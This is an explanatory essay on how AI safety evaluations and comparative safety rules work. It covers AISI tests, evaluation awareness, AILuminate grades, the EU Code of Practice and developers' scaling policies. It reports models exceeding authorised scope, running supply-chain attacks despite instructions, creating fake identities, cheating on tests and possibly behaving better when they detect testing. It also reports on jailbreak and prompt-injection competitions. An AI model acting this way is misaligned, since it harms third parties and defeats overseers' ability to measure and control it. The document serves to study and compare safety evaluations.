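AISI's own tests also showed large relative progress but a shared failing. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but several hours with a later generation of models, an improvement of about 40 times. They still found some way around the rules of every system they tested.

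### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of unauthorized actions by three OpenAI models in a simulated security test. The task covered only certain systems, but some of the models attacked software outside that scope through supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The tests ran without the cyber classifiers, which normally block this kind of activity.

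Because the models faced the same simulation, the result supports a clear but narrow claim: under these conditions, Astra completed unauthorised attacks more than four times as often as Sol. It doesn't show that Astra was four times as willing to attack, because a completed attack also takes skill:

**rate of completed attacks = rate of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds**

The results would have been the same if both models had tried in 30% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. Astra is more skilled than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports another AISI test, in which models tried to take over a well-defended simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. But AISI also found that Astra did a range of unauthorised things more often than the other two models, including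 steps short of a completed attack, such as creating fake identities. Skill is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A single rate also doesn't show whether a model asked for permission before attacking. Astra often did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have stopped some of Astra's attacks by answering "no", but would have had no such chance with Sol or GPT-5.5, which never asked.

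Sol's 6.3% is low only by comparison. At that rate, 11 runs give a better than even chance of at least one completed attack, and one attack on widely used software could harm many people. GPT-5.5's zero doesn't guarantee safety either. If AISI had run that model 50 times, a true rate of almost 6% could still have produced no attacks. A weak model may also look safe in such a test only because it lacks the skill to complete an attack.

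Sol has acted outside its limits in tests that were not fully simulated. During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It reviewed 122 runs and found actions beyond the permitted scope in ten. One of the ten was among the 35 runs with Sol, and the other nine were apparently all among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Sol again had the lower rate, but that did not help anyone its actions affected. With only 35 runs, Sol's true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%.

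Other tests give very different figures for Sol, and one reverses the ranking of Sol and Astra. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post from the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures and contrasts them with the independent findings. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests by taking out-of-scope or prohibited actions.

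| What the tester counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks in the simulation | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Attempts to cheat on cyber tests | 12.6% | – |
| Runs with actions outside the permitted scope | 3% | Mythos 5: 21% |

OpenAI's test and AISI's simulation put Astra and Sol in opposite orders. OpenAI has an interest in a good result for its new model, but both results could be correct. Astra may respect a clearly named target and still go too far in a longer task where the limits are harder to interpret. Instructions seemed to matter in AISI's simulation, since Astra completed attacks only occasionally after AISI specified the scope more precisely. A selector would have to know which situation is closer to the planned use before calling either model safer.

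### When models recognise a test

AISI named another limitation as the main one, which is that Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If a is the share of tests in which this happens and the model then behaves perfectly, the result is:

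**measured misbehaviour = misbehaviour in ordinary use × (1 − a)**

The table applies this to three invented models with a limit of 5%, which none of them meets in ordinary use. In one case *a* is 60% for every model, and in the other it grows with capability.

| Model | Rate in ordinary use | Measured rate if a is always 60% | a if it grows with capability | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
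| Least capable | 10% | 4.0% | 20% | 8% |
| Middle | 14% | 5.6% | 50% | 7% |
| Most capable | 20% | 8.0% | 80% | 4% |

If evaluation awareness affects all the models equally, the ranking stays correct, but the threshold becomes too lenient and the least capable model wrongly passes. The tester also needs more data, because the gaps between the models' misbehavior rates shrink as the rates fall. Separating the least and most capable models at 1.96 standard errors takes about 100 separate test cases per model at their ordinary rates and about 270 at the lower rates seen in testing. If awareness grows with capability, both methods fail. The most capable model misbehaves most in ordinary use but ranks first and is the only one to pass.

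Measurements suggest that newer models are better at telling tests from real interactions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked whether each was a test. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect recognition. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI.

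These scores depend only on how a model orders the records. Li and colleagues chose such a measure because asking about tests may make a model more suspicious of everything, and a uniform increase in suspicion leaves the order unchanged. An increase that affects some records more than others would still distort the scores. The ranking of the models can also change with the source of the real interactions. Differences in which model wrote the replies in those records explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

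The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they appeared to be observed. It also cites a finding that models which mention being tested don't behave very differently as a result. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals that correspond to test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open-weight models, concludes that no single measure captures evaluation awareness.

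If only five of 25 models behave differently under observation, the distortion is not shared. Those five would look safer than they are and could rank above better models, while a threshold would still work properly for the other 20. Comparisons between versions of one model can be distorted in the same way. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and in 80% later. A lower rate of misbehaviour in the later version could mean better behaviour or just better recognition of tests.

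Awareness of being in a simulation can also raise measured misbehaviour, because a model may attack more freely if it concludes that nothing there is real. Astra's 29.2% could therefore be higher or lower than its rate in a comparable real situation. If Astra recognises simulations more often than Sol does, the gap between their rates is also uncertain. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

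### When a safety score measures capability

A safety ranking can be accurate and stable but still mainly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general capability and the amount of computing power used in training, including tests of truthfulness and of resistance to a fixed list of attacks. Tests of bias and of resistance to attackers who adapt to the model were much less closely related to capability. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of flattery and of knowledge useful in making weapons.

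If a safety score correlates with capability at 0.9, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in it, so the safety ranking will largely repeat the capability ranking. Suppose a model's expected truthfulness score is 40 plus half its capability score. A model with a capability score of 90 and a truthfulness score of 84 is one point below its expected score, while a model with a capability score of 60 and a truthfulness score of 75 is five points above.

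A buyer who wants true answers should still take the model that scores 84, because it doesn't matter to the user why an answer is true. The adjusted scores are more useful to someone who wants to know which developer's safety methods work. A threshold on such a test will also stop being useful over time, because as models become more capable, they will all eventually pass it, even if no developer does more work on safety.

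The mistake is more dangerous when a selector treats a good score on one of these tests as evidence of general safety. Results from the red-teaming competitions suggest that resistance to adaptive attacks is still largely separate from capability. When the researchers later tried attacks from the 2025 competition on 19 models, the similarly capable o3-mini and o4-mini differed substantially in robustness, and GPT-4.5 was not much more robust than the far smaller GPT-4o. A year later, Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between capability and robustness, and the most vulnerable model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was highly capable. In AISI's simulation, the more capable model did worse, partly because its skill helped it complete the attacks.

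### When only the comparison transfers

The case for ranking on safety is still stronger than these failures suggest, because an absolute rate of harmful behaviour can be almost meaningless outside the test that produced it. In the 2025 competition, 5.7% of direct attacks through the chat succeeded, compared with 27.1% of indirect attacks through material that the agent read. A test with nine direct attacks for every indirect one would give an overall rate of 7.8%, while an even mix would give 16.4%. Neither rate would apply to a company whose agents receive a different mix.

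How successes are counted matters as much. The 62,000 successes were about 3.4% of all attempts, but the organisers' success rate, which counts user sessions, was 12.7%. The attackers in the 2026 competition also knew more than real ones usually would, including the agent's previous conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Anyone setting a 5% limit has to specify the attacks, the number of attempts and the unit of counting.

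A comparison avoids much of this. If real attackers succeed only a tenth as often as the participants did, the rates of 8.5% and 0.5% become 0.85% and 0.05%, and one model is still 17 times as vulnerable as the other. The selector can choose the more robust model without knowing how much lower the real rates are. Attacks that work on robust models usually work on weaker ones too, which is some evidence that the ranking will hold for new attacks. The opposite results for Astra and Sol suggest that it may not hold when the kind of misbehaviour changes.

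Absolute rates can also go out of date quickly. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences with no reported successful attacks until attackers adapted to them. They plan to repeat their competition regularly with new scenarios and the latest models. Results from different rounds won't be directly comparable, but each round can show which current models resist attacks best.

Comparing models doesn't provide all the information needed to decide whether to use even the best one. Suppose an organisation gives its agents ten million jobs a year, one job in 1,000 offers an opportunity like the one in AISI's simulation, and safeguards stop 99% of attacks. At the simulated rates, Sol would complete about 6 attacks a year and Astra about 29. If the safeguards stopped only 90%, the numbers would be about 63 and 292. The ratio between the models is the same in both cases, but the organisation might add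 more protection at the lower numbers and abandon the project at the higher ones. The ratio would change if Astra were better than Sol at getting past the safeguards. If they stopped 99% of Sol's attacks but only 95% of Astra's, Sol would complete about 6 a year and Astra about 146.

Comparing models is much more useful if one of them has a record in real use. If a current model has caused two incidents in a year of normal work, and a new one misbehaves half as often across several tests, one incident a year is a reasonable first estimate for the new model. Some official safety rules compare new models with existing ones, but this protects people only if the existing model's record was acceptable.

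## Safety rules that compare a model with other models

A rule that compares a new AI model with existing ones must specify which models serve as the comparison, what the tester measures, and what happens to a model that does worse. Current rules differ on all three. One only affects a published grade, while others help determine how much outside testing a model gets or whether its developer must delay it.

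### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, grades chatbots on a safety test called AILuminate. The tester gives each chatbot a set of prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and specialised advice, and a group of AI models counts the responses that violate a written standard. MLCommons compares each chatbot with a reference model, which combines the two best-scoring open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

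Four of the five grades in version 1.0 depend on how a chatbot's violation rate compares with the reference model's, while the top grade has a fixed limit. The last two columns of the table show the grades for two invented reference rates.

| Grade | Violation rate required | If the reference rate is 2% | If the reference rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% | Above 3% |
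| Fair | More than 1.5 and up to 3 times the reference | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

A chatbot that violates the standard in 2.4% of its responses has 1.2 times the first reference rate of 2%, so it is graded Good. If MLCommons switched to a reference model with a rate of 1%, the same chatbot would have 2.4 times the reference rate and drop to Fair. Only a chatbot graded Excellent would be certain to keep its grade after such a change.

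According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), MLCommons lists as a limitation that its grades are relative and not an absolute measure of safety. A grade of Good means that a chatbot is competitive given the current state of the art. If the reference model gave violating answers to 20% of the privacy prompts, a chatbot that did the same would get a Good for privacy.

The relative grades protect against some errors by the judges. If the judges miss half of all violations regardless of the model, the ratios stay the same and so do the four lower grades. But a chatbot with a true rate of 0.18% would be measured at 0.09% and wrongly get an Excellent. If the judges instead wrongly flag 1% of acceptable responses, no chatbot can get an Excellent, and the ratios shrink. For example, a chatbot with a true rate of 6.4% should get a Poor if the reference rate is 2%, because its rate is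 3.2 times as high. Its measured rate would be only about 2.5 times the measured reference rate, so it would get a Fair.

The fixed limit is also hard to verify. To be 95% sure that a chatbot's violation rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 responses with no violations. Testing each of the 12 hazards this way would take about 36,000 responses.

A grade has no consequences unless a buyer or regulator attaches them. A company that accepts only chatbots graded Good or better is using a rule that mostly compares them with other models, though it may look like a fixed threshold.

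### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The European Union reduces scrutiny of models that seem no more dangerous than earlier ones. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The European Commission says these duties apply to only a few developers. Those developers can show that they comply by signing and following a code of practice.

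Under the main safety rule in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted, a developer judges a model's risks without comparing them with those of other models. The developer must define measurable risk tiers and explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It may release a model only if each systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment.

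Some of the other duties depend on a comparison with a "safe reference model". To qualify, a model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the Code, developers are presumed to know enough about models they built themselves. There must also be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

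A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question, and must know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must also all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Developers have a reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so the Code requires state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's full abilities.

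The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model may qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk. The table shows the main duties a developer can skip.

| Duty | When the developer can skip it |
|---|---|
| Having independent evaluators test the model | The model is similarly safe for the risk being tested |
| Giving independent evaluators free access after release | The model is similarly safe for the risk being studied |
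| Updating the report on its most capable models every six months | The model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
| Publishing a summary of the model's report | The model is similarly safe |

Even with a favourable comparison, the developer must assess the new model, judge its risks acceptable before putting it on the market, justify the comparison to the AI Office and report serious incidents. But it can skip independent testing, although outside testers are probably the most likely to notice a failing that the developer's models share. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider has tested it.

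Requiring every score to be no higher than the old model's is stricter than it looks, because noise alone can make an equally capable model fail. With five benchmarks whose noise is independent, such a model would pass only about 3% of the time. Allowing each score to be up to 1.96 standard errors higher would raise this to 88%, but a model that is truly one standard error more capable on every benchmark would then pass 40% of the time. Samwald and colleagues require developers to add a safety margin for measurement error, which favours the rule without this allowance.

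If the reference model later loses its status, for instance because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference model or carry out all the duties it skipped. This helps protect against a reference model that only seemed safe, although the new model may stay in use during those months.

The Code's second comparison exempts developers from having to protect a model against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than one available for free. But a model that is weaker overall may still be better at a particular dangerous task, so the exemption makes sense only if the free model is at least as good at everything that matters for safety.

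The AI Office can now check how developers use these rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 and that it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some requests concerned independent evaluations and monitoring after release, the two areas where a "similarly safe" model needs less outside testing.

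### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' own safety policies also contain comparisons, usually with competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles abilities that could cause severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

When OpenAI introduced the current version of the framework in April 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism.

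Being more protective than a developer with weak safeguards may not mean much. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50%. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards to stop only 60%, they would still be more protective than the rival's, but they would let through 40 times as many dangerous requests as before. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent such a large reduction, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether that condition was met.

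Anthropic has gone further in making its promises depend on rivals. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment in February 2026. Under version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026), a commitment to delay depends on what competitors are doing.

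| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
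| Anthropic has no clear lead, and at least one competitor with such a model can't make a strong safety argument | No specific commitment to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding condition, which a model meets if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but this doesn't oblige it to pause.

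Another rule requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor that adopts a much better protection, if Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic does not necessarily have to delay a model to do this. Comparing Anthropic with the best competitor can raise standards, while the OpenAI clause can only lower them because it makes the comparison with a careless competitor.

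### The marginal-risk argument

Rules that depend on rivals rest on the idea that a developer should count only the risk its model adds to the risk that already exists:

**marginal risk = total risk with the new model − total risk without it**

Comparing a new model with the one it would replace can be a sensible way to decide whether to release it. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests a day to an existing chatbot that helps with 4% of them, and a new chatbot would help with 3%. If everyone switches, the number of harmful answers falls from 40 to 30 a day, so blocking the new chatbot because it misses a 1% standard would leave people worse off.

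The result depends on whether the new model only replaces an old one or also attracts new requests. If the new chatbot attracts 500 harmful requests that nobody would otherwise have sent, it gives 45 harmful answers a day, five more than before. At these rates, about 333 extra requests would cancel the benefit. A developer that makes a marginal-risk argument therefore has to estimate how people will use the model, not just compare two test results.

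Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a pause helps depends partly on where the customers go. Suppose that 30 of every 100 customers use a careful developer's model, which carries one unit of risk per customer, and 70 use rival models, which carry two. The total is 170 units. If the careful developer withdraws its model and all its customers switch to rivals, the total rises to 200. If none of them do, it falls to 140. More generally, withdrawing the model lowers the total if:

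**share of customers who switch to rivals < own risk per customer ÷ rivals' risk per customer**

Here, the pause helps if fewer than half of the customers switch. The calculation assumes that risk grows with the number of customers, which fits everyday misuse better than a catastrophe that a single user or model could cause. It also assumes that rivals don't react. They might speed up to win the departing customers, or pause too because the first developer has made pausing easier.

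The marginal-risk argument is weakest when several developers use it at once. Suppose five companies each offer a model that could help someone build a weapon, and an attacker needs only one of them. Removing any single model leaves four, so each company can correctly say that its marginal risk is close to zero, even though removing all five would eliminate the risk. A rule that counts only marginal risk would hold none of the companies responsible for a serious danger.

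Anthropic limits its own argument to risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. But five companies acting together, or a regulator, may be able to avoid a risk that one company can't.

Anthropic also sets conditions for using the argument. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it has to publish a comparison with competitors, explain how this affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, both have to approve the risk report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. These conditions make the argument visible and harder to use casually, but they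 don't set a level of risk at which it stops being acceptable.

### How small increases add up

A series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. Suppose a regulator allows each new model to carry up to 10% more risk than its predecessor. If every developer uses the full allowance, the risk after n steps is:

**risk after n steps = original risk × 1.1ⁿ**

The risk almost doubles after seven steps and is 2.6 times the original after ten. A developer that releases four models a year would take ten steps in two and a half years, though no release would look much worse than the one before.

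If a regulator allows each new model to carry up to 10% more risk than the one before it, the risk can keep growing. The regulator can prevent this by allowing every later model at most 10% more risk than the original model. Alternatively, it can keep the 10% allowance at each step but cap the total, for example at 1.5 times the original risk. If every model used its full allowance, the cap would take effect at the fifth step, where the risk would otherwise reach 1.61 times the original.

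Neither rule limits the combined risk if people keep using the old models alongside the new ones. The regulator needs a limit on total risk for that. The table sets the risk of the original model at 1 and assumes that each model carries as much risk as the rule allows.

| Rule | Risk of the tenth successor | Combined risk if all eleven models stay in use |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% above the predecessor | 2.59 | 18.5 |
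| At most 10% above the predecessor, capped at 1.5 | 1.50 | 15.1 |
| At most 10% above the original | 1.10 | 12.0 |
| Total risk of at most 5 | Depends on which older models remain | At most 5, so some models must go |

With a total limit of 5, the original and three successors that each use the 10% allowance would total 4.64 units. Adding a fourth successor at 1.46 would exceed the limit, so the developer would have to make it much safer or retire an older model. A total limit also accounts for growing use, since a model with ten times as many users may cause ten times as much harm even if it is no more dangerous per user.

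Drift can happen even if the rule allows no increase at all, because tests miss small changes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases and its successor in 5.5%. With 1,000 separate test cases for each model, the successor would look significantly worse only about 7% of the time. Detecting the increase 80% of the time would take about 31,000 cases per model. Drift is much easier to detect when the latest model is compared with the original. After ten successive increases of 10% each, the rate would be about 13%, and 1,000 cases per model would almost certainly reveal the difference.

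A fixed original reference also has problems. The model has to remain available, and the tester has to run it on every new version of the test. Ratios also work poorly when the original couldn't do something dangerous at all. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, and 10% more than zero is still zero, so a strict rule would forbid any later model that ever completed one. That might be the right policy, but a regulator should choose it deliberately. Most importantly, a fixed reference keeps allowing the original's level of risk, even if that level was too high.

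The EU rule could allow dangerous capabilities to increase gradually. A "similarly safe" model can become the reference for the next one once its developer has completed the required assessment and reported it. Samwald and colleagues also let developers disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk. If a reference model scored 40% on a test of dangerous skills and each successor gained two points, the fifth successor would score 50%, and the developer might call every step minor. The Code limits this by requiring each model's risks to be acceptable in absolute terms. How well the limit works depends on the tiers the developer has defined.

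### Objections to absolute limits

An absolute limit stops drift, but the choice of number is often poorly justified. Suppose a company decides that its agents may cause at most one serious incident a year. If they have 1,000 opportunities a year to cause one, they can misbehave in at most 0.1% of them. If they have 100,000, the limit is 0.001%. A company that can't say which estimate is closer has hardly any basis for choosing a limit, even though it knows exactly how much harm it will accept.

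A limit on ability is even harder to derive, because someone has to estimate how much harm the ability would lead to. The EU Code leaves this mostly to developers, who define and justify their own tiers. Two developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models while both following the Code.

Defining the threshold in words can be just as difficult. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and wrote that it had been hard to make measurable. One problem was how to treat a case where AI tools made research much faster but something else slowed it down, so overall progress stayed constant. Under the July version, that case does not cross the threshold.

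Tests also change while the limit stays the same. In 2024, Anthropic stopped requiring tests to be specified in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often, and partly because fixed ones could miss new risks or be too cautious. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine its size. A better harness can push an unchanged model over a limit. A tester who compares two models can run both again in the new harness, but only while the older model is available and the new harness suits both.

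A developer also has a reason not to admit that a model has reached a limit when the consequences are expensive. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports this as one of the justifications for the new policy, since reaching a threshold under the old one could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Comparative rules create similar temptations. A developer under the EU Code saves work by finding that its new model is no more capable than an old one, and Anthropic can end a required delay by concluding that it has lost its lead. Comparative rules therefore still need someone independent to check the result.

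The objection that rivals will offset one developer's restraint is strong when a company limits only itself, but much weaker when the limit applies to everyone, because customers then can't switch to a less careful rival. Anthropic accepts this, and recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules, since under a national limit customers could still use a model from a country without one.

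## Rules that combine a minimum standard with a ranking

Someone choosing a model can exclude unacceptable ones with a fixed limit, then rank the rest to pick one. MLCommons combines the two approaches in its AILuminate grades, four of which are relative and one fixed.

If a hospital uses the same scores for the minimum standard and the ranking, the order of the two steps makes no difference. If any model passes, the top scorer among those that pass is also the top scorer overall. The order matters when the two steps measure different things or use different data.

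### Screening before or after the ranking

A company wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions well and helps with at most 5% of harmful requests. It has three candidates.

| Model | Customer questions answered well | Harmful requests it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| U | 91% | 8% |
| V | 88% | 4% |
| W | 84% | 2% |

If the company screens for safety first, it excludes U and selects V. If it ranks first and tests only the winner, it rejects U and ends up without a chatbot, although V would have been acceptable.

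Screening first gives every unfit candidate a chance to pass the safety test by luck. If there are ten unfit models and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 40% of the time, and the ranking then selects an unfit model. Ranking first and testing only the winner keeps the risk at 5%. To reduce the risk to about 5% when screening all ten, a company needs a stricter test that each unfit model has only a 0.5% chance of passing.

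A minimum safety standard, whether applied before or after the ranking, protects against a failing that all the candidates share, provided that the safety test can detect it. If the standard is too lenient, the ranking alone determines which model is chosen.

A screen can also compare candidates with each other. *Statistical Screening, Selection, and Multiple Comparison Procedures in Computer Simulation* (Goldsman and Nelson, 1998) describes a pilot study of 25 computer designs that keeps every design whose average is within a margin of the best one's. For eight AI models with accuracies near 85%, each tested on 200 separate questions, the margin for 95% confidence would be about nine points. This saves work because later tests can concentrate on the remaining candidates, as in *Statistical Selection of the Best System* (Goldsman, Kim and Nelson, 2005). But the top scorer always passes, so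 this kind of screen can't reject every candidate, even if all of them are weak.

### Choosing the best candidate or nobody

Nelson and Goldsman (2001), in *Comparisons with a Standard in Simulation Experiments*, studied methods that compare several simulated systems with a "standard" and choose the best system only if it beats that standard. In an example from the 1998 tutorial, an investor compares several strategies with a government bond fund and keeps the fund unless one of the strategies has a higher expected return.

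At a confidence level of 95%, the method offers two guarantees:

- If no candidate is better than the standard, the selector keeps the standard at least 95% of the time.
- If the best candidate beats both the standard and every other candidate by at least δ, the selector chooses it at least 95% of the time.

The selector sets δ in advance as the smallest difference worth detecting. A candidate that is better by less than δ may lose to the standard or to a rival more than 5% of the time.

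The procedure has two stages. The tester first runs a small sample of tests to see how much each system's results vary, and then calculates how many tests each one needs in total:

**number of tests = (g × standard deviation ÷ δ)²**

The constant g depends on the number of candidates, the size of the first sample and the confidence level. Halving δ quadruples the number of tests. At the end, the tester picks the candidate with the highest average only if it beats the standard by more than a set margin.

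The margin is necessary because the best of several results is partly luck, and the margin must grow with the number of candidates. If the standard is a fixed number and the candidates' errors are independent, the margin is 1.64 standard errors for one candidate, 2.32 for five and 2.57 for ten. With a 90% threshold and 200 letters per model, the best of ten models would have to score about 95.5%. A model with a true accuracy of 93% would reach that score only about one time in ten. With 2,000 letters, the required score falls to about 91.7%, and the same model would almost always reach it.

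The rule therefore protects well against adopting a model that is no better than the standard, but with little data it often rejects good models. That is reasonable when the standard is a safe existing method, such as doctors writing the letters. If the existing method is dangerous, the margin makes it harder to replace.

Testers can save a lot of work by dropping weak candidates during testing. Kim (2003), in *Comparison with a Standard via Fully Sequential Procedures*, took one observation at a time from each system and eliminated a system once it was clearly behind. In one simulation with 100 candidates, this sequential method needed 5,726 observations on average, while a two-stage method needed 772,964. The weaker candidates in that simulation also had the most variable results, so the two-stage method took most of its observations from them. When the weaker candidates varied less, the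 sequential method needed 1,751 observations and the two-stage method 5,443.

### Comparing every candidate with a reference model

The standard can also be a reference model run on the same test as the candidates, so that anything that shifts all the scores together shifts the standard too. Kim adds that running the standard is useful even when its average performance is already known, because a simulation simplifies reality in the same way for every system and so usually estimates differences between systems better than absolute performance. The same is often true of AI benchmarks.

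Nelson and Goldsman warn that common test conditions, such as shared questions, can be counterproductive when the standard is a known number. Kim explains that conditions that favour one inferior candidate tend to favour all of them, while the standard stays the same. However, shared questions don't make every kind of mistake more likely. If ten unfit models each have a 5% chance of passing and their luck is identical, either all ten pass or none do, so the chance that any passes is only 5%, compared with 40% if their luck is independent.

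Testing a reference model adds its own noise to the comparison, but having it answer the same questions as the candidates allows pairing, which reduces that noise. In one of Kim's simulations with five candidates, the sequential method needed an average of 419 observations when the standard was a known number. When the standard was a system that also had to be tested, the average was 991 if the systems' results were independent, 517 if their correlation was 0.5, and 268 if it was 0.75.

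As with AILuminate's relative grades, a candidate can do well in such a comparison and still share a failing with the reference model.

### Why the winner's score flatters it

Choosing the highest score favours luck as well as quality, even if the test treats every model fairly.

In the earlier example of ten candidates that share nothing, the winner scored 1.72 but its true quality averaged only 1.38, so its score overstated its lead over the pool average by about 0.34:

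**overstatement = selection intensity × variance of noise ÷ standard deviation of scores = 1.54 × 0.25 ÷ 1.12**

With the same spread of quality and noise, the overstatement is about 0.19 for three candidates and 0.56 for a hundred. For ten candidates, halving the noise cuts it to 0.09. If all ten are equally good and the noise is at its original level, the winner's whole lead of 0.77 is luck.

The overstatement hardly matters if the selector only needs one model, since the top scorer is still the best choice given the scores. But when the selector compares the same score with a threshold, the overstatement can make a model pass that should fail. If the threshold is 1.5, the average winner's measured score is 0.22 above it, but its true score is 0.12 below.

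Retesting the winner on fresh questions solves this problem. The winner's luck on the first test doesn't carry over, so its second score will average 1.38, its true quality. Only the second score should be compared with the threshold, because averaging the two scores would keep half of the overstatement, or 0.17. Running the same questions again would remove luck due to randomness in the model's answers, but not luck due to questions that happened to suit it.

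A selector who can't run a retest could instead multiply the winner's lead by W, the weight that the earlier formula gives to a model's lead over its pool. This corrects the score on average, but only if the selector has a good estimate of W.

A retest removes only the winner's luck, not an error that affects both sets of questions.

### Twenty attempts at one threshold

Retesting works for a single winner, but a developer whose model fails may change it slightly and submit it again. Suppose that a test wrongly passes 5% of unfit models, and that a developer submits 20 unfit variants whose results are independent. The chance that at least one passes is:

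**1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%**

If each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error reaches 95% after independent tests of 59 variants. That error rate therefore gives little protection if the number of attempts is unlimited.

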